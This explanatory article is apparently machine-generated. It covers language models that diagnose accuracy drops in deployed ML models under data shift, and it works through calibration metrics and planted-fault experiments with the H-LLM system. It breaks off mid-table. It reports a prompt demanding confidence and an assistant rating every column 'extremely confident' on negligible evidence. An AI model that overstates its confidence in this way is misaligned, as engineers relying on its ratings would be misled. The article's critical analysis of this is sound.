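# Language Models as Diagnosticians of Model Failure Under Data Shift, and Whether Their Stated Confidence Tracks Accuracy

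## The task and how success is measured

Machine-learning models that hospitals, banks and online services use for predictions often become less accurate after deployment, because the data they receive stop resembling the data they learned from. An engineer usually looks for the cause, but a large language model can do part of this work. It receives summary statistics from before and after accuracy fell, and returns a list of possible causes, most likely first, with a confidence rating for each.

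In an invented example, a hospital runs a model that predicts diabetes from eight measurements, including age, body mass index and fasting glucose. The model is right about 86% of the time for a year, then its accuracy falls to 71% within a week. Accuracy fell because one of the hospital's two laboratories switched its glucose reports from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, and nobody told the data team. That laboratory now reports a glucose level of 100 as about 5.6, so the model scores the patient as though their glucose were extremely low. Here, the diabetes predictor is the deployed model, and the language model that has to explain the drop in accuracy is the assistant.

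### What can change in the data

A data shift is any difference between the data a deployed model was trained on and the data it now receives. Shifts are usually classified by which part of the data changes, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) illustrates the classification with clinical examples. In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs X changes while the probability of the outcome Y given X stays the same. For example, a model trained on elderly patients may now receive data from younger ones, but doctors diagnose both groups by the same logic. In an outcome shift, which many papers call concept drift, the probability of Y given X changes. New clinical guidelines can cause this overnight, since the same blood values then lead to a different diagnosis.

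Label shift falls between them. The outcome becomes more or less common, as in an outbreak, while people with the disease look the same as before, and so do people without it. Suppose the share of patients with diabetes rises from 10% to 20%. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds of having it rise by a factor of 2.25, so readings that used to mean a 30% risk now mean about 49%. The relation between inputs and outcome changes, but because the odds change by the same factor for everyone, label shift is easier to correct than an outcome shift of arbitrary shape.

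The laboratory's switch of units is a data-quality fault, because it changed the recorded values but not the patients or the disease. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates the true value of an input from the value that the data pipeline records. In its example, a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave sees a drop in recorded listening. People may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Alternatively, a failed join between two database tables may have filled some users' activity counts with zeros, in which case the users have not changed. The recorded shift can be identical in both cases, but a change in the users may require retraining the model, while a failed join requires fixing the pipeline.

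A recording fault can also look like an outcome shift. Suppose 20% of users are inactive, and 40% of inactive users leave, compared with 10% of active users. Then the join fails for half of the active users, and their activity is recorded as zero. The group with zero recorded activity grows from 20% to 60% of users, and the share of that group who leave drops from 40% to 20%. Anyone who sees only the recorded data would conclude that inactivity had become a weaker sign of leaving.

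### What the assistant receives and returns

*Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2024) prints some of the main prompts used by H-LLM, the best-known system for this task. The language model first receives summary statistics for every input column, before and after the shift: the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and quartiles. H-LLM also divides each variable into ten bins and reports the deployed model's accuracy in each, to show where the errors are concentrated. A free-text field holds any known context, such as an outside event. The prompt does not include individual records.

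For the hospital, the glucose line would stand out. If the laboratories handle equal numbers of patients, the mean falls from 100 to about 53, the standard deviation rises from 15 to about 48, and the minimum drops to around 3, while the other seven columns barely change.

The language model must next propose several causes. H-LLM uses one template to elicit a set number of mutually exclusive possibilities and another to elicit the evidence behind each hypothesis. The templates also present the deployed model's degradation as a fact, which rules out the answer that nothing is wrong. A reasonable list for the hospital might contain a change of units at one source, a fault that writes near-zero values, and an influx of patients with low glucose. A useful hypothesis is specific enough to check, unlike "the data have drifted." For example, it takes a minute to confirm or reject the hypothesis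 that all glucose values below 30 come from one laboratory.

The assistant then ranks the hypotheses and attaches a confidence rating. H-LLM uses several formats: five verbal grades from "extremely confident" to "completely unsure", a score from 1 to 10, and percentages that must add up to 100. Grades and ten-point scores put hypotheses in order, but a 9 doesn't necessarily mean "right nine times in ten", so a researcher has to choose how to convert these ratings into probabilities before comparing them with accuracy.

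Percentages avoid that problem, but a list that must total 100% leaves no room for a cause that is missing from it. If the true cause is on the list in seven cases out of ten, the percentages still add up to 1.0 per list, while the average number of correct hypotheses is only 0.7. The assistant therefore overstates its confidence by an average of 0.3 per list, however it divides the total. The wording of the request can also encourage overconfidence. H-LLM's template includes the instruction "Prioritize making more confident beliefs. Avoid being uncertain."

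### What counts as the true cause

Scoring the list requires a right answer to compare it with, and there are several candidates.

An experimenter can plant a fault, for example by multiplying part of the glucose column by ten, and see whether the assistant names glucose. What was changed is then beyond dispute, but the change may have had no effect. In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) plant faults in question-answering systems whose stages pass data along a chain, and they point out that later stages can absorb a disturbance. A fault may also do harm but leave no trace in the material the assistant sees. The selection rules in *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a comparison of diagnostic methods for software failures, exclude such cases.

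Scoring can also go wrong when two planted faults fall in the same time window. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) audits the labels of one software data set in which this happens in 13 of the 57 windows. An assistant that names the other fault may be marked wrong for a sensible answer. One remedy is to have people check the labels against the data. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026), three engineers separately review the evidence for each case and a senior colleague settles their disagreements, so that the label records what an expert should see in the data, not merely which command the experimenter ran.

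Experimenters also plant faults from a short list, so an assistant that knows the list can guess the cause more easily. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* gives the example of RCAEval, a test set with faults in only five services per system, where a blind guess among the five is right 20% of the time. *DataTrace* (2026), a test of agents that diagnose data pipelines, guards against lucky guesses by planting each fault with a reference path of supporting evidence and grading the named cause and the evidence separately.

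Real failures have no planted cause to check a diagnosis against, so evaluations usually use the cause that engineers recorded when they fixed the problem. Both the recorded cause and the assistant's answer are prose, so deciding whether they match takes judgement. Automatic measures of word overlap do this badly. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), which covers cloud outages, notes that engineers tend to write "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. An answer that describes A well but gets B wrong still shares most of its words with the reference.

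Human raters need a scale for judging hypotheses, and *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-point one for failures in driverless mining trucks. A 5 means the same defect and mechanism as the known fix; a 4 means the same defect with a partly wrong mechanism; a 3 means a real contributing factor or the correct subsystem, but not the defect. Scores of 4 and above count as correct, and counting 3 as well would raise every accuracy score without any change in the assistant. The paper also checks whether a hypothesis points to the code that the engineers changed. This check needs no rater, but an assistant can name the right file and still wrongly explain what happened there. An engineer's finding can also be wrong, because investigations often stop at the first fix that works.

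In their theory, Rauba and colleagues define the best diagnosis as the one that leads to the repairs with the lowest expected error. This suits a hospital that mainly wants a working model again, but it can reward a diagnosis that names the wrong cause. Deleting every record with a glucose value below 30 and retraining could recover much of the lost accuracy whether the cause was a change of units or a broken sensor. A correct diagnosis can also go unrewarded if no repair is possible yet, for instance because the remedy is to collect a new variable. The result also depends on the test data. H-LLM tests repairs on a backtesting window, the data that arrive between the shift and its detection. This works for a sudden, lasting change, but during a gradual one the window mixes old conditions with new.

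A statistical test is the easiest standard to apply and the weakest. It compares a column's earlier and later values and reports whether they differ by more than chance would produce. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that such a test gives little information about whether a parsing error or an ordinary seasonal change caused the difference. The change may also be harmless. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) describes a case where new data lie far from the deployed model's decision boundary, on the correct side, so the model is still right. Leest and colleagues point out that the size of a shift doesn't determine its importance either. A failed join that blanks a whole group of columns may do almost no harm, while a short delay in refreshing one other column does serious damage.

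The same answer can therefore pass by one standard and fail by another. "The glucose column contains corrupt values" passes a statistical test and probably leads to a workable repair. An engineer who knows the units changed might give it a 3. If the answer is scored against a planted label, the result depends on whether the experimenter wrote "glucose" or "glucose, wrong units".

### Scoring the list

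Once the true cause is established, the basic score is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the true cause is among the first k hypotheses. If an assistant ranks it first in four cases out of ten, and second or third in three more, top-1 accuracy is 0.4 and top-3 accuracy is 0.7. These figures mean little without the scores for random guessing, which are 0.125 and 0.375 when one of eight columns is at fault.

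The score also depends on how complete a match has to be. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of cloud failures, scores the location and type of the fault separately, then requires both to be correct. In the hospital example, the location is the glucose column and the type is a change of units. An assistant could be good at finding the location but bad at identifying the type.

### Scoring the confidence

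Stated confidence can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. It is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, define this formally as a share t of correct answers among all answers given with confidence t. A calibrated assistant is therefore wrong in 30% of the cases where it states 70% confidence. Confidence discriminates well if right answers tend to receive higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the overall level. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, stress that being perfect on one measure does not guarantee the other.

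The common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Lower is better. Researchers often use groups of equal width; *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), for instance, uses 15.

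The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is again better. The score is strictly proper, meaning that an assistant gets the best expected score only by giving the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is 0.4, a confidence of 0.4 gives an expected score of 0.24, and any other confidence gives a higher one.

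Two hypothetical assistants diagnose the same ten cases. Each ranks the true cause first in four of them, so both have a top-1 accuracy of 40%. The first assistant gives its top hypothesis a confidence of 0.9 in every case. The second gives 0.6 in the four cases where it is right and 0.2 in the six where it is wrong.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant (always 0.9) | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
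| Second assistant (0.6 or 0.2) | 0.28 | 1.0 | 0.088 |

The first assistant's answers form one group with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.4, a gap of 0.50. All 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer are tied in confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is (4 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9²) / 10, or 0.49.

The second assistant gives four answers with a confidence of 0.6, all right, and six with a confidence of 0.2, all wrong. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are therefore 0.4 and 0.2, and their average, weighted by the number of answers, is 0.28. AUROC is 1.0 because the right answer has the higher confidence in all 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The Brier score is (4 × 0.4² + 6 × 0.2²) / 10, or 0.088.

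The second assistant is therefore miscalibrated, but its confidence perfectly separates correct diagnoses from wrong ones. An engineer who took a confidence of 0.6 literally would expect four in ten of those diagnoses to be wrong, but none are. Acting only on diagnoses with confidence above 0.5 would still accept all four correct ones and reject all six wrong ones. With enough past cases to learn from, the miscalibration is also easy to correct by replacing 0.6 with 1 and 0.2 with 0.

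The first assistant's confidence can't be fixed this way. The best correction replaces each 0.9 with 0.4, which brings the calibration error to zero and the Brier score to 0.24 but leaves AUROC at 0.5. The engineer then knows the overall success rate but not which four diagnoses to believe. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) describes a system that gives 0.8 to every answer and is right 80% of the time, with all its errors coming from confusing minutes with hours. Its confidence is calibrated but no lower on these errors, even though they are predictable.

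*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares confidence signals using a standard decomposition of the Brier score, which separates the two effects. The score equals reliability error minus resolution plus a base-rate term, which is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for both assistants. Reliability error is the squared form of the calibration gap. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy departs from the overall accuracy. The first assistant has a reliability error of 0.25 and no resolution, so its score is 0.49. The second has a reliability error of 0.088 and the maximum resolution of 0.24, which cancels the base-rate term, so its score is 0.088.

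Ten cases are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge an assistant. If one wrong diagnosis had received a confidence of 0.7 instead of 0.2, the second assistant's AUROC would drop from 1.0 to 0.83. The calibration error has a further weakness because it depends on how the answers are grouped. If all ten of the second assistant's answers are put in one group, average confidence is 0.36 and accuracy is 0.4, so the error falls from 0.28 to 0.04 even though the answers are the same.

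The gap between confidence and accuracy also depends on which event the confidence refers to. All the figures above treat it as the probability that the first hypothesis is right. If the true cause is among the first assistant's top three hypotheses in seven of the ten cases, comparing its stated confidence of 0.9 with that rate gives a gap of 0.2 instead of 0.5.

### Ranking within a case and confidence between cases

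The ten-case scores use one number per case and do not reflect the order of the hypotheses below the first. An assistant can be good at ordering the causes of one failure but poor at indicating which failures it has understood, or the reverse.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives an example of the second situation. A model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Every answer to an easy question gets a confidence of 0.95, and every answer to a hard one gets 0.05. This confidence is perfectly calibrated, and with equal numbers of easy and hard questions its AUROC across all answers is 0.95. However, it is useless for choosing between two answers to the same question, because they always have the same confidence. The paper proposes another measure, within-question discrimination, which compares right and wrong answers only when they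 belong to the same question. When diagnosing a deployed model, confidence that rose only with the size of the change in the statistics would have the same problem. It would be high for every hypothesis about an obvious fault and low for every hypothesis about a subtle one.

When percentages must add up to 100, an assistant can easily rank the causes of each failure correctly yet give percentages that are not comparable between failures. Suppose it offers four causes for one failure, at 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and two causes for another, at 55 and 45%. Both rankings may be correct, but the 55% is higher than the 40% partly because the list is shorter. A rule that accepts any hypothesis above 50% would accept only the 55% one, even though the assistant rated the two causes in that case almost equally. The diagnostic workflow for trucks has a related limit. A language model rates the hypotheses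 for one incident against each other, and Seegers and colleagues state that the scores are not comparable between incidents.

Rauba and colleagues measure the certainty of a diagnosis by its entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one cause has all the probability and highest when the causes share it equally. Three causes with probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 have an entropy of 0.23, compared with 1.10 for an even split. Entropy measures only how concentrated the probabilities are, so a low-entropy diagnosis may still give 0.95 to the wrong cause.

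An engineer working down the list for a single failure needs the list to be well ordered but can ignore the confidence scores. A hospital that wants software to apply a repair automatically whenever confidence passes 0.8 needs that score to correspond to the same chance of being correct in every case.

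## Theory: what summary statistics can reveal about a cause

If two causes would produce the same summary statistics, an assistant cannot tell them apart from those statistics alone. If it still reports a confidence of 0.8 in one of them, it must be relying on something else. Splitting the drop in accuracy into parts shows when the statistics cannot separate two causes.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy

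Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, separate the effect of a covariate shift from that of an outcome shift. Let 0 stand for the old data and 1 for the new. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Z₀(x) is the expected loss at input x in the old data, and Z₁(x) is the same quantity in the new data. Then

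E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

where E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and new data. The left side is the rise in the error rate. The part in round brackets is the covariate term: it holds the error rate for each kind of patient at its old level and changes only how common each kind is. The remaining part is the outcome term, which takes the new mix of patients and changes the error rate for each kind. The quantity that links them, E₁[Z₀], is the error rate the deployed model would have had if only the mix had changed.

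This calculation needs Z₀ at every input in the new data, but nobody can estimate it for inputs that never occurred in the old data. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) therefore compares the old and new relations only on inputs common to both data sets. This splits the drop in performance into three terms: one for familiar but difficult inputs becoming more frequent, one for a changed relation on the common inputs, and one for poor performance on inputs that were rare or absent before. In the paper's example, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia falls from 70% accuracy there to 61% in Maryland. Reweighting the West Virginia records may help if most of the drop comes from familiar but difficult cases, but if it comes from people who were rare or absent in the West Virginia data, someone has to survey them.

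In the hospital example, accuracy fell from 86% to 71%. If the two laboratories handle equal numbers of similar patients, accuracy is still 86% for one laboratory and has dropped to 56% for the other. Glucose values near 5.6 never occurred in training, so this method would attribute all 15 points to unfamiliar inputs. That is correct, but the engineer would still have to discover the change of units.

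### Different causes, identical statistics

Suppose a deployed model has two yes/no inputs, A and B. In the old data, it is right 45% of the time when both are present and 95% of the time otherwise. Each input is present in 20% of records, independently of the other, so both are present in 4% and overall accuracy is 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.93. In the new data, each input is present in 40% of records, and accuracy has dropped by 0.18 to 0.75. The cause of the drop depends on how often A and B now occur together.

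| A and B in the new data | Share of records with both | Accuracy if only the inputs had changed | Drop due to covariate shift | Drop due to outcome shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Never together | 0 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.20 |

If A and B always occur together, covariate shift explains the whole drop. If they are still independent, it explains a third. If they never occur together, the new mix of inputs is easier for the model, so the relation between inputs and outcome must have become much worse for it. The mean of A, the mean of B and overall accuracy are the same in all three rows. Standard deviations and quartiles don't distinguish the rows either, because the mean of a yes/no input determines them.

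By Bayes' rule, the odds between two causes after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability under one cause to its probability under the other. Apart from sampling noise, the scenarios in the table predict the same statistics, so this ratio is 1. If experience suggests that the "independent" scenario is three times as common as the "always together" one, an assistant choosing between them should have 75% confidence in "independent" both before and after seeing the statistics. An assistant that reports 95% is overconfident, even if its answer is right.

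Accuracy figures for each value of each input, which H-LLM also receives, rule out some of these possibilities. When A and B always occur together and nothing else has changed, accuracy is 0.45 with A present and 0.95 with A absent, and the same holds for B. Independent inputs can't produce that pattern with any accuracies between 0 and 1. Less extreme patterns remain ambiguous, however. Suppose accuracy is 0.63 when A is present and 0.83 when it is absent, and again the same for B. There are at least two explanations:

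- A and B are independent, and accuracy has dropped by 0.12 for every combination of inputs. Covariate shift then explains 0.06 of the total drop and outcome shift 0.12.
- A and B occur together in 28% of records, with accuracy of 0.60 when both are present, 0.70 when only one is, and 0.8625 when neither is. Covariate shift then explains 0.12 and outcome shift 0.06.

A single extra number, the share of records with both A and B, would settle the matter.

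### Which further information would help

In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) work out when a set of averages is enough to estimate a model's performance on new data without labels. They reweight the old records until the chosen averages match those of the new data, then measure the model's error on the reweighted records. Matching the mean alone may not be enough. A column with half its values at −1 and half at +1 has the same mean as one with half at −2 and half at +2, but a model that changes its prediction at 1.5 would separate the values only in the second column.

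Their sufficient condition, called alignment, is that the disagreement between any two models of the type in question at input x can be written as a constant plus a weighted sum of the chosen statistics at x. Matching the averages then limits the error of the estimate to λ, the smallest combined error that one model of that type can achieve on both data sets. A large λ means that the old and new relations conflict, which reweighting old records cannot fix.

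For linear models with squared error, alignment requires the average of every input, every square and every product of two inputs. The hospital's eight inputs give 8 means, 8 squares and 28 products. A table of means and standard deviations supplies the first 16 numbers but none of the products, which would show whether two inputs occur together. For decision trees, alignment requires the share of records in every region that any tree could define, and there are far too many regions to list. Amoukou and colleagues approximate this by dividing each input, and the model's predictions, into ten bins.

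Estimating performance is still easier than finding a cause. Amoukou and colleagues note that without further assumptions, infinitely many transformations could have turned the old data into the new. They therefore assume that the shift started in a small set of inputs, possibly together with the outcome, and that everything else depends on these as before. If one smallest set generated the shift, an analyst with enough data can find it by looking for the smallest set whose reweighting makes the old data match the new. The assumption may be false if a fault has altered many columns at once.

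A wrong assumption can have large consequences, as Leest and colleagues show with their music service. They used two standard methods to estimate a deployed model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Importance weighting reweights old records on the assumption that the users have changed. Optimal transport pairs old records with new ones on the assumption that only the way the data are recorded has changed.

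| What changed | Error if one assumes no change | Error of importance weighting | Error of optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true, and did worse than assuming no change when the assumption was false. An engineer could tell which method to trust from a flag that marks each failed join, because the flag records how the pipeline produced the value. More records of the same kind would not help the engineer choose.

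### Does a good diagnosis have low entropy?

Rauba and colleagues define a diagnosis ζ as a probability distribution over a finite list of causes, where ζ(z) is the probability of cause z. A policy π then turns the diagnosis into a choice of repairs. They propose entropy, their measure of certainty, as a proxy for the quality of a diagnosis, partly because it varies smoothly with the probabilities.

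In symbols, their optimal diagnosis, judged by the error left after repair, is

ζ* = arg min E[R(a)], with a drawn from π(·|ζ)

where R(a) is the deployed model's expected loss after repair a. Rauba and colleagues prove that this diagnosis has zero entropy, meaning that it puts all its probability on one cause. The proof assumes that the system chooses a repair in two steps. It first draws one cause at random, using the probabilities in the diagnosis, and then chooses a repair as if that cause were certain.

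Under this assumption, the expected error is a weighted average, Σ ζ(z) r(z), where r(z) is the average error left by the repairs for cause z. A weighted average can't be lower than its smallest member, so putting all the weight on the cause with the lowest r(z) minimizes the expected error. If two causes tie for the lowest r(z), any mixture of them is equally good, so the proof shows only that at least one optimal diagnosis has zero entropy.

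The same reasoning applies to the highest r(z), so a zero-entropy diagnosis can also be the worst possible. Suppose the hospital's model has an error rate of 0.15 after repairs for a change of units, 0.20 after repairs for a broken sensor, and 0.30 after repairs for an influx of new patients. An undecided diagnosis that gives these causes probabilities of 50, 30 and 20% has an expected error of 0.195. Being certain of the change of units lowers this to 0.15, while being certain of the broken sensor raises it to 0.20 and being certain of the influx raises it to 0.30, although all three of these diagnoses have zero entropy.

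The definition also uses R(a), which nobody knows when making the diagnosis. An assistant has to rely on the evidence, which sometimes supports an undecided answer. If the "always together" and "independent" scenarios are equally likely a priori, the correct diagnosis is 50% each. This diagnosis has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two causes, so the measure ranks the only justified answer as the worst.

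The result also depends on the two-step assumption. An engineer who can't decide between a change of units and a broken sensor would more sensibly send all samples to the other laboratory until somebody has telephoned than pick one of the two causes at random. If that response leaves an error rate of 0.14, and the policy chooses it only when the diagnosis is split, then a split diagnosis is optimal and the result no longer holds.

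Another proposition is that an optimal diagnosis exists if the set of repairs is compact (closed and bounded) and R is continuous. The policy must also respond continuously to changes in the diagnosis. This condition is missing from the proposition, but the two-step assumption guarantees it. Knowing that an optimum exists is little help in finding it. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that listing all possible causes and assigning them well-calibrated probabilities is hard.

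### What statistical methods recover from full data

An analyst who has individual records and outcomes from before and after the shift can estimate the covariate and outcome terms directly. SHIFT, a method from Singh and colleagues, uses two stages of hypothesis tests to do this for the whole dataset and for slices of it.

The "Where?" stage tests whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance τ in any slice of the data above a minimum size ε. The user sets both values, for example 5 percentage points of accuracy for τ and 5% of the data for ε. The null hypothesis for outcome shift is that E₁[Z₁ − Z₀ | X in G] ≤ τ for every slice G above the minimum size, and covariate shift has a matching null hypothesis. Rejecting either hypothesis means that the corresponding shift has reduced performance by more than τ in at least one slice.

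The "How?" stage then searches for the inputs responsible. For each candidate set of inputs, the null hypothesis is that a shift in those inputs alone accounts for the loss in every slice, to within τ. SHIFT keeps the candidates it fails to reject. If A and B now always occur together, A alone is a poor explanation, because doubling A's frequency while leaving B independent would put both in 8% of records and explain only 0.02 of the 0.18 drop. With enough data, SHIFT would reject A alone, and B alone for the same reason, and keep the pair.

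If the true candidate is on the list, SHIFT discards it at most a fraction α of the time in large samples. Singh and colleagues set α at 0.05. The number of wrong candidates that survive has no similar limit, and more of them survive in small samples. SHIFT displays each surviving candidate's p-value as its "flag strength", but the p-value is not the probability that the candidate is the cause.

Comparing data one column at a time can show which inputs shifted but not which shifts matter most to the outcome. In one of their simulations, the means of two inputs both fall from 1 to 0, but one input has 25 times as much weight in determining the outcome. SHIFT flags only that input, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two distributions, flags both. Someone with only a table of means couldn't tell which shift mattered more either.

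The most convincing result comes from two real hospitals. When Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts readmission from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay, its accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points. SHIFT found a slice covering 41.8% of the new patients in which accuracy fell by 15.4 points. Its leading explanation for both kinds of shift was the number of emergency department visits. SHIFT did not show what was wrong with this variable, but the researchers inspected the data extraction and discovered that the two hospitals had extracted it differently. After they corrected it, the test for covariate shift was no longer significant.

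SHIFT's covariate tests require overlap, meaning that every input in the new data could also have occurred in the old data. When overlap fails, Singh and colleagues suggest restricting the new data to the range it shares with the old data. For the hospital with the changed units, this would remove every patient from the affected laboratory, and the fault would disappear from the analysis. SHIFT also relies on accurate estimates of the old and new error rates at each input.

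*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to data as they arrive. It runs one test on the inputs and another on prediction errors, and the error test adjusts for mild covariate shifts. If only the error test raises an alarm, the diagnosis is an outcome shift, but if the input test has also detected a change, it is a covariate shift too severe for the adjustment.

Other methods divide the drop in accuracy between several changes, but the split can depend on the order in which the changes are applied. Suppose A and B are independent in the new data, and the outcome shift has lowered accuracy by 0.1875 wherever at least one of them is present. If the inputs change first and their relation to the outcome second, 0.06 of the drop is attributed to covariate shift and 0.12 to outcome shift. In the reverse order, the figures are 0.1125 and 0.0675, because fewer of the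 old records contain A or B. Shapley values average each change's contribution over all possible orders, giving about 0.086 and 0.094 here. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use them to divide a change in performance among the processes that generate the data.

This method needs a known causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. If A and B now always occur together and A influences B, the Shapley values attribute 0.06 of the drop to A becoming more common and 0.12 to B's new dependence on A. If B influences A instead, they attribute 0.06 to B becoming more common and 0.12 to A's new dependence on B, for the same data. The records alone do not determine which graph is correct.

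*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) works without a causal graph by using decision trees to choose the factors, such as the share of employed applicants who earn under $50,000. Across 250 shifts in US census data, these factors left less than 6% of the change unexplained on average. But the method explains changes in a model's average prediction, not its accuracy, so it needs no outcomes and can't detect an outcome shift. Bewley and colleagues report the entropy of their explanations only as a measure of simplicity, and they test separately whether the explanations match the effects of reweighting the data.

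*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the causal graph to include the software and the outside world. An engineer would first find the responsible subsystem, then the component within it, and look for an external explanation if no internal fault accounts for the shift. The procedure can end in "Cannot Determine", which an assistant cannot answer if the probabilities of its listed causes must total 100%. The procedure assumes a correct map and detailed records from every part of the system, and controlled experiments are still future work.

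### Prior knowledge and real assistants

Unlike these statistical methods, an assistant can use general knowledge. In the hospital's new data, the lower quartile of glucose is about 5.6 and the upper quartile is about 100. Their ratio is about 18, the conversion factor between mmol/L and mg/dL. A broken sensor would be unlikely to produce that ratio by chance, so an assistant can reasonably be highly confident that the units changed, even without individual records. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular assistant would identify the ratio.

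Theory also can't supply the prior odds, which determine how an assistant should divide its confidence when the statistics are ambiguous. Suppose that at one company, nine in ten ambiguous failures are outcome shifts. An assistant that always names outcome shift with 90% confidence is calibrated there. If an experimenter plants equal numbers of covariate and outcome shifts that produce the same statistics, the same assistant is right only half the time and appears overconfident by 40 percentage points.

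## Experiments with planted causes

When experimenters plant a fault, they know the right diagnosis, so planted faults are the most direct test of whether an assistant can identify a cause from summary statistics. Rauba and colleagues ran the main experiments of this kind on H-LLM, which uses GPT-4 as its assistant. Guan and colleagues describe H-LLM as the first self-healing system to use language models for diagnosis. Most of the tests use simulated patients with eight measurements, much like those in the hospital example.

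### How H-LLM works

H-LLM first monitors the deployed model's errors with the Drift Detection Method, a standard algorithm that needs no language model. When the algorithm raises an alarm, H-LLM collects post-shift data for a set period, then fills its prompt templates with statistics from before and after the shift.

H-LLM samples several diagnoses from the assistant, then uses further calls to have it reconsider its evidence and hypotheses. Some prompts are limited to which columns are responsible, while others allow any plausible reason. For each hypothesis, the assistant writes a sentence of evidence and then a score from 1 to 10 based on that evidence. Rauba and colleagues describe this as a relative score for deciding which hypotheses deserve most attention when choosing repairs.

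H-LLM then requests three kinds of repair: general suggestions, slices of data to delete, and slices that need their own model. The general suggestions, such as adding new variables to control for the season, were often impossible to carry out in the experiments. An interpreter turns each remaining suggestion into code, and H-LLM tries it on the backtesting window. H-LLM adopts the repair with the lowest error if it beats the unrepaired model. The cycle takes 20 to 40 seconds.

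This trial protects the deployed model from false alarms, which drift detectors often raise. In a false alarm, the template still states that the model has degraded, so the assistant has to invent a cause, but the trial rejects any repair that doesn't help. False alarms would also be a good test of stated confidence, because every cause the assistant proposes for one is wrong. In their study of alarms, Rauba and colleagues report only recovery times and accuracy, not the confidence scores.

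### Sample diagnoses

Rauba and colleagues print three diagnoses with their scores. "There are outliers in the data" received a 9, because the maximum values of many variables had risen sharply. Incorrect data transformations received an 8. Data entry errors received a 10, because the lowest insulin value in the new data was negative, which is impossible in a real patient.

The evidence for the 10 is weaker than it looks. The simulation draws insulin from a normal distribution with a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 45, which puts about 3% of values below zero. A few hundred records from before the shift would almost certainly include negative values too, and the prompt gives the old minimum next to the new one. If negative values were just as common before accuracy fell, they cannot explain the fall. The hypothesis may still have been right, since the experimenters had corrupted some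 of the data.

A longer list in the appendix contains ten issues, including "Decrease in BMI" and "Change in quartile values". Most restate the statistics, yet none scored below 6.

Another example shows how much the answer depends on the format. The columns had barely changed. Mean glucose went from 99.6 to 100.5, with a standard deviation of 15, and mean age went from 49.7 to 49.9. Under the template, the grade "extremely confident" is reserved for overwhelming evidence, but the assistant gave it to all eight columns. When a second prompt asked for percentages, the assistant gave each column 12.5%, favoring none of them. Rauba and colleagues rightly present the even split as the appropriate response to weak evidence, but anyone who scored the verbal grades would conclude that the assistant was nearly certain each of the eight columns was a cause.

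Accuracy had dropped across the whole range of every column while the columns themselves hardly changed. This pattern suggests an outcome shift, but neither answer used it. The template's question about which columns are at fault steers the assistant away from that diagnosis.

### Accuracy after repair

In the simulated diabetes study, the experimenters switch the sign of six of the eight coefficients that relate the measurements to diabetes, and also multiply some of the values in a few columns by a large factor. Without repair, the deployed model is right about 44% of the time. H-LLM does much better than retraining on the new data, as long as most values are intact.

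| Share of values corrupted in three columns | Accuracy after retraining | Accuracy with H-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.77 | 0.95 |
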